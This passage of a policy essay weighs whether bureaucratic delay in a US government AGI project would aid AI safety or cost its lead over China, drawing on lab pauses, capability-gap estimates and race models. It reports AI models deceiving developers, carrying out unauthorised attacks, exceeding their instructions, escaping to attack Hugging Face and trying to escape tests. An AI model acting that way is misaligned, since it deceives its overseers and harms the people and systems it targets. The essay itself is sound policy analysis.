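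The current administration hasn't treated every check as an obstacle either. In June 2026 it asked Anthropic to pause a release that it considered dangerous, and used export controls when the company didn't. Inside the testing office, it let some units regain many more of their lost civilian posts than others. Cyber assessment fell from ten posts to five, then rose to nine by January 2026, while land warfare fell from 19 to four and rose only to five.

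A safety check can also fail without being removed. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters advised against launching Challenger in cold weather. NASA managers, who were behind schedule, challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. The launch went ahead, and all seven astronauts died.

Hurried governments therefore don't always remove checks first. Checks seem to last longer when the people running them can stop the work and a failure would be public. American vaccine makers couldn't sell a dose without regulators' permission, and the public would have heard about a harmful vaccine. The Pentagon's testers have less power because they rely mainly on reporting problems to Congress. Evaluators in a classified AGI project could easily have even less, with no authority to stop the work and few people allowed to read their reports.

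### What the companies did with their pauses

Two laboratories stopped some of their training on purpose in the summer of 2026, and both have described how they used the time.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber risks. Engineers isolated the research computers from the internet and tried to break into their own systems. They also extended the monitoring system, which now normally alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff should then pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work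 to the new secure systems first, so that this work would restart soonest.

Ordinary friction can't provide that ordering. A purchasing office handles requests by date, value or priority rating, and nobody there would know that an alignment experiment should come before a training run.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. It built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. The company said it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

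Even planned pauses may achieve less than intended. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then ran more evaluations and concluded that the model, Astra, had reached its Critical threshold for hacking ability, which required stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Later in September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model invented false identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

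The next decision was stricter. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In alignment tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions in order to finish a task. OpenAI kept the base model and set out to train safer versions from it. The delay was short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. But the tests had found a specific fault and changed what the company released, whereas a month's delay from a bid protest would not have revealed the deception.

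Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it, because a company has strong financial reasons to decide differently next time and its competitors might not be so careful. He wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release. This is a good argument for public authority over AI, but his proposal depends on competent assessors who can block a release, and slow purchasing rules would not provide them.

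### The employees' letter

The letter of July 2026 shows how people inside the companies view the same choice. Its more than 1,300 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They believe the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control.

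*Pacing the Frontier* asks the government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI research. It does not ask the government to slow AI immediately. It says that industry, government and society may need an option to buy time, and that the world does not yet have the means to use that option across all the leading developers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. By 30 November, OpenAI was proposing shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

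IFP considers "pacing" too vague and suggests a definition. Officials would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to other work, such as making models safer, strengthening society's defences or spreading existing AI. IFP thinks AI might still improve much faster than today under such a policy, and warns that slowing it would have downsides, such as delaying cures for diseases.

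Bureaucratic friction does little to make AI development safer. The delay doesn't depend on how dangerous a project is, so it would slow a harmless project as much as a dangerous one. It also doesn't move anyone to safety work. A capability researcher whose chips are late will probably spend the time designing a better training run.

### When an accident could do as well

An unplanned delay could still do much of the work of a pause if several things were true:

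- The safety team could keep working, which means it would need its own staff, computing power and clearances before the delay began.
- The project already had a model capable enough to be worth studying.
- Leaders would not grant waivers to capability work alone.
- Someone with the power to stop or change the project would see the results and act on them.
- Progress would not simply catch up when the delay ended.
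- No less careful rival would use the same months to overtake.

The first two conditions make a large difference by themselves. Suppose a late chip order delays a project by six months. If 60% of the safety team can keep working, and they learn half as much from the models they have as they would from the newest one, the delay yields about 1.8 months' worth of full safety research. That is slightly less than a planned two-month pause would yield with the whole team working on the newest model. These shares are guesses. A project with a well-equipped safety team would gain more from the delay, while one whose testers were still waiting for clearances might gain almost nothing.

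Congress could make delays more likely to improve safety by writing some of these conditions into the law that sets up the project. It could give the evaluators a separate budget, exempt them from hiring limits, reserve part of every computing cluster for them and require their consent before a new model went into use. The evaluators could then use delays to test models, and could delay a model themselves by withholding consent.

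## Would the delay hand the lead to less careful rivals?

A government project that absorbed every leading American laboratory could probably stay ahead of China for a year or two, even if bureaucracy slowed it considerably. But a project that took over only one laboratory could fall behind the other laboratories within months. So the risk of losing the lead depends at least as much on which companies stay outside the project as on how slow it is.

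### Who could overtake it?

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. If one Chinese company fell behind, another could take its place.

American companies are closer rivals. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its figures up to May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's and Anthropic's best each scored between 156 and 157, and Meta's scored 155. Eight points corresponded to about four months of progress, so the three rivals were within roughly two months of OpenAI. The margins of error overlap, so the true gaps could be close to zero.

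The remaining group is developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese laboratories make most of the best open-weight models, so the two groups overlap. Epoch AI finds that open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

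### How many months ahead is the United States?

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

CAISI, the US federal testing office, reached a similar estimate in spring 2026. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was an estimated eight months or so behind. CAISI estimated each model's ability from which questions it got right and how hard they were. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the model seemed only about two months behind.

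The measured gap between models depends heavily on the test, because models score close together on easier ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% against 78%. This also helps explain why Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported, from Stanford University's AI Index, that Anthropic's top model led by just 2.7% in March, though a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

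In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Kimi K3 was much weaker at exploiting software flaws. The size of that gap is uncertain because CAISI based its preliminary estimate of the skill on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

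Most later estimates still give the United States a clear lead. In September, Volz and Metz reported in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (2026) that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report from the Center for a New American Security, gives a range of three to 12 months. By late November, Ahmed was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

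Seven months is a reasonable starting estimate of American companies' lead over Chinese companies, though four or nine would not be surprising. All these estimates compare models that companies have released or let others test, so the real lead could be longer if American companies keep better models in-house than Chinese companies do.

### The lead in computing power

The American lead in compute is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compared Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power Horinger could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100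 chips (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

China's largest sites will probably fall further behind the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continued, Horinger would have about 3% of the largest site's capacity at that point. Other Chinese sites may grow faster, but Cottier and Bye found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger today.

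China has a more severe shortage of chips than of data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, about 43% of the 56 gigawatts in the United States. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

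Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones despite having far fewer chips, partly because they get help from abroad. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). In November, the US government and the American companies moved to block all three.

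### Are the rivals less careful?

Chinese laboratories have published less evidence of care than the leading American ones. In September 2025, CAISI tested several DeepSeek models using a common jailbreaking method. The most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the same test. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek's models are poorly protected against misuse, but weaker evidence about how the company would handle a model that deceived its developers.

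The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades companies on their published safety practices. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Three Chinese companies got grades in the D range, but so did Meta and xAI. The grades reward companies for publishing safety plans in the Western style, so they may be unfair to companies that answer mainly to Chinese regulators. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, though signing is weak evidence of what a company does.

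A developer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to how careful it is. If the government merged Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of the lowest-graded American companies would remain outside the project. If it took over only one, the project's nearest rivals would probably be about as careful as the project itself, and perhaps more careful if officials cut back the project's testers as they did at the Pentagon.

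A developer of open models may be careful during training and still create more risk afterwards. Once the weights are public, other people can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model or repair every copy. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. But outsiders can also study an open model and use it for defence. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the attack by OpenAI's escaped models in July.

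A slow government project could also strengthen rival developers by neglecting customers. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) argues that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If the government project stopped selling its models, many businesses would switch to other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

### What slows China down?

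China's government has wasted a lot of money on chips. In Wuhan, a company called Hongxin planned a 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion) chip factory with local government backing. It closed in 2021 without making any chips for sale. The next year, anti-corruption investigators detained several people connected with the national chip investment fund, including its head.

But the waste hasn't stopped production. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. China backed many companies at once, so a few expensive failures did less damage than they would have with a single supplier.

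Chinese chips are also hard to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. According to the Financial Times, Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use them. If these reports are right, a policy meant to make China self-sufficient slowed one of its best laboratories, much as an American rule on buying domestic equipment might slow a government project.

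The many reports of half-empty Chinese data centres are poor evidence that Chinese AI research is slow. Everlyn and colleagues call the idea that these data centres stand empty a lazy assumption, and note that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

China may also be less interested in the race to AGI than Americans suppose. Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to a congressional committee on competition with China, said that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services rather than achieve AGI. Some Chinese companies do aim for AGI, however, and DeepSeek has said publicly that this is its goal.

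### Would a US takeover make China centralise?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a Forethought note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, suggests that merging the American projects might prompt China to merge its own. If China merged faster or more efficiently, the American lead would shrink. Their best guess is that China would speed up and try harder to steal model weights, so the United States would be hardly more likely to reach AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

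The Soviet Union responded quickly to the American atomic bomb but slowly to the American Moon programme. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin created a special committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later. But it didn't formally approve a plan to land people on the Moon until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and rival design bureaus then competed for resources. Stalin acted after seeing a weapon work, so China might respond more to a startling AI model than to a change in how America organises its AI work.

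China could gain a lot by centralising, because its compute is spread over many companies. Everlyn and colleagues find that the largest technology company leases about a fifth of the country's data centre capacity. In theory, a merger could give that company's researchers up to five times as much capacity, though much of it runs ordinary websites and would be useless for training. A merger would also cause friction, since dozens of competing laboratories would have to agree on a leader and a technical plan.

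### Pooling compute

Hadshar and Davidson weigh the benefits of pooled chips against the delays of bureaucracy. They also argue that a project that moves faster early on builds a longer lead, which gives it more time to pause later without being overtaken.

Hadshar and Davidson think that time would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first becomes able to threaten humanity's survival. But politicians who had created the project to beat China might refuse to pause even with a long lead. They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

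Bureaucratic delays would shorten the project's lead and leave less time for a pause. If the project is seven months ahead and loses three months to contract disputes and clearances, it has only four left to study a dangerous model.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much compute a national project could pool. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the United States hosts about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers, and China 15%. That is a five-to-one ratio, but an American project might be unable to pool all the compute in the country. Companies use many of these chips to serve customers, and some chips designed by Google and Amazon need different software from Nvidia's.

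In *AI 2027*, the fictional OpenBrain ends up with 2.5 times its earlier share of the world's compute. This would speed up research less than proportionally, because researchers run the most useful experiments first and many experiments have to be run one after another. The pooled chips would speed the project up by about 27% if each doubling of compute made progress 20% faster, or by about 13% if each doubling made it only 10% faster.

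### How long would the lead last?

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of a rival when the government takes over. Work stops for three months while officials settle contracts and clearances, which cuts the lead to four months. The project then progresses 20% more slowly than its rival, so the lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month and disappears after another 20 months.

The calculation subtracts the standstill from the starting lead, then divides the result by the slowdown. The table changes one number at a time. In the rows on pooled compute, friction cuts the project's speed to 80%, and the extra chips raise it from there.

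| Case | Starting lead (months) | Standstill (months) | Project's speed compared with rival's | When the lead runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 7 | 3 | 80% | 20 months after work restarts |
| Shorter lead | 4 | 3 | 80% | 5 months |
| Longer lead | 9 | 3 | 80% | 30 months |
| No standstill | 7 | 0 | 80% | 35 months |
| Long standstill | 7 | 6 | 80% | 5 months |
| Mild friction | 7 | 3 | 90% | 40 months |
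| Heavy friction | 7 | 3 | 60% | 10 months |
| Pooled compute adds 10% | 7 | 3 | 88% | About 33 months |
| Pooled compute adds 25% | 7 | 3 | 100% | Never; it stays at 4 months |
| Pooled compute adds 50% | 7 | 3 | 120% | Never; it is back to 7 months after 15 months |
| American rival outside the project | 2 | 3 | 80% | Before work restarts |

The initial standstill matters most when the lead is short. With a four-month lead, three months of contract disputes would use up most of it before the project has trained anything. The ongoing slowdown matters more if AGI is years away, because the lost time keeps adding up.

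A 25% gain from pooling would cancel the 20% slowdown, and the gain is 27% under the more optimistic assumption about *AI 2027*'s figures. So pooling could plausibly offset moderate friction in a race with China, though it would not recover the months lost at the start.

If the takeover happened in January 2027, work in the starting example would restart in April and the lead would run out in December 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human researchers by the end of 2027, when the American project would still be ahead, but by only about 2.2 months. Friction would therefore be more likely to leave the project without time for a pause than to let China overtake it before AI reaches that level.

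These figures assume that China doesn't steal the weights, that automated research doesn't suddenly speed up either side, and that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the project's.

### A slower leader may slow its followers

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, argue that people should ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide China's progress into a part that comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and a part that it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. The House Committee on Homeland Security also finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

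If half of China's progress comes from following the Americans, a 20% slowdown in the American project would slow China by 10%. The four-month lead left after the standstill would then last 40 months instead of 20. If nearly all of China's progress comes from following, China would gain little ground until the Americans had almost stopped. Nobody has measured the share reliably, so half is only an illustration.

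Whether the project sells access to its models could matter more than its pace. A secret project that sold nothing would give Chinese companies no outputs to copy. But if other American companies stayed outside the project and kept selling advanced models, Chinese companies could copy those models' outputs instead. The project's delays would then do little to slow China.

### A model of the race

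A shorter lead can make AI more dangerous even if no rival overtakes the leader. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why with a simple mathematical model.

Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.75 has a 25% chance of causing a disaster.

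A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know each other's capability, the project leads by 0.6 and the enmity is 0.8. If the project chooses a safety level of 0.75, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.15. Winning that way is worth slightly less to it than letting the project win, which is worth 0.75 times 0.2, or 0.15, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety that far. If the project were any safer, the other team would have a reason to take the risk and overtake it.

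The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.8, if friction cuts the project's lead from 0.6 to 0.3, its safety level falls from 0.75 to 0.375 and the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%. If friction instead puts the rival 0.4 ahead, the rival's safety level is 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

The danger is greatest when the teams are evenly matched, because even a tiny cut in safety is then enough to win. Each team has a reason to take slightly fewer precautions than the other, until neither takes any and the risk reaches 100%. Real companies are more restrained than this, as OpenAI was when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

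The model also suggests how merging American laboratories might affect risk. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, everyone knows them, and the enmity is again 0.8. The average risk is then 87.5% with five teams and 75% with two. With fewer teams, the gap between the best and the second best is usually bigger, so the leader can be more careful without losing its lead. A government takeover that left several American companies out of the merger and still racing would lose much of this benefit.

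### If the rival cares less about safety

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team dislikes disaster equally. The third column of the table instead covers a rival that takes no precautions. To beat such a rival, the project must keep its safety level just below its lead.

| Position | Risk if both teams fear disaster equally | Risk if the rival takes no precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Project 0.6 ahead | 25% | 40% |
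| Project 0.3 ahead | 62.5% | 70% |
| Teams level | 100% | 100% |
| Rival 0.4 ahead | 50% | 100% |

Falling clearly behind an equally careful rival is safer than keeping a narrow lead over it, but if the rival is reckless, falling behind and being tied are the worst outcomes. How much a government should worry about losing its lead therefore depends heavily on how careful its rivals are, and there is little evidence about that.

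It also depends on how much the government cares who wins. In the original model, a narrow lead of 0.3 is worth 0.375 to the government. A rival's lead of 0.4 is worth only 0.1, even though disaster is less likely in that case. Someone who cared only about avoiding disaster would prefer the rival's lead.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats capabilities as fixed, so the project can't lose its lead gradually as in the earlier arithmetic. A lead of 0.6 doesn't correspond to any number of months, and all teams have the same level of enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster leaves every team with nothing. A country that expected to escape the worst of a rival's accident would have less reason to worry about that rival's carelessness.

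### Agreements, and why friction is a poor signal

Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could agree to be more careful than the model predicts, but they don't work out how. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies that problem using a model of two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ruins both. Each firm would eventually prefer to stop, provided its rival did too.

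If each firm can see at once when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, they stop before the danger gets out of control. Either can safely stop first because its rival will follow. But both may keep racing until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be one that never stops.

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities. This seems to conflict with the previous paper, but the two are about different kinds of information. Knowing that a rival is close behind tempts a team to cut corners, while knowing that the rival has stopped makes it safer for the team to stop too. A secret government project would hide both its progress and whether it had stopped.

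Agreement between the two countries looks difficult. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Volz and Metz reported that expectations for a serious AI agreement were low. At Davos in January, Dario Amodei said he would prefer a slower pace but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Bureaucratic delay would do little to persuade rivals to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival can respond to a stop with confidence because stopping is permanent and deliberate. Chinese officials who learned that an American project was waiting for chips would expect it to restart when the chips arrived. They would have no reason to slow their own laboratories in return, and good reason to use the time to catch up.
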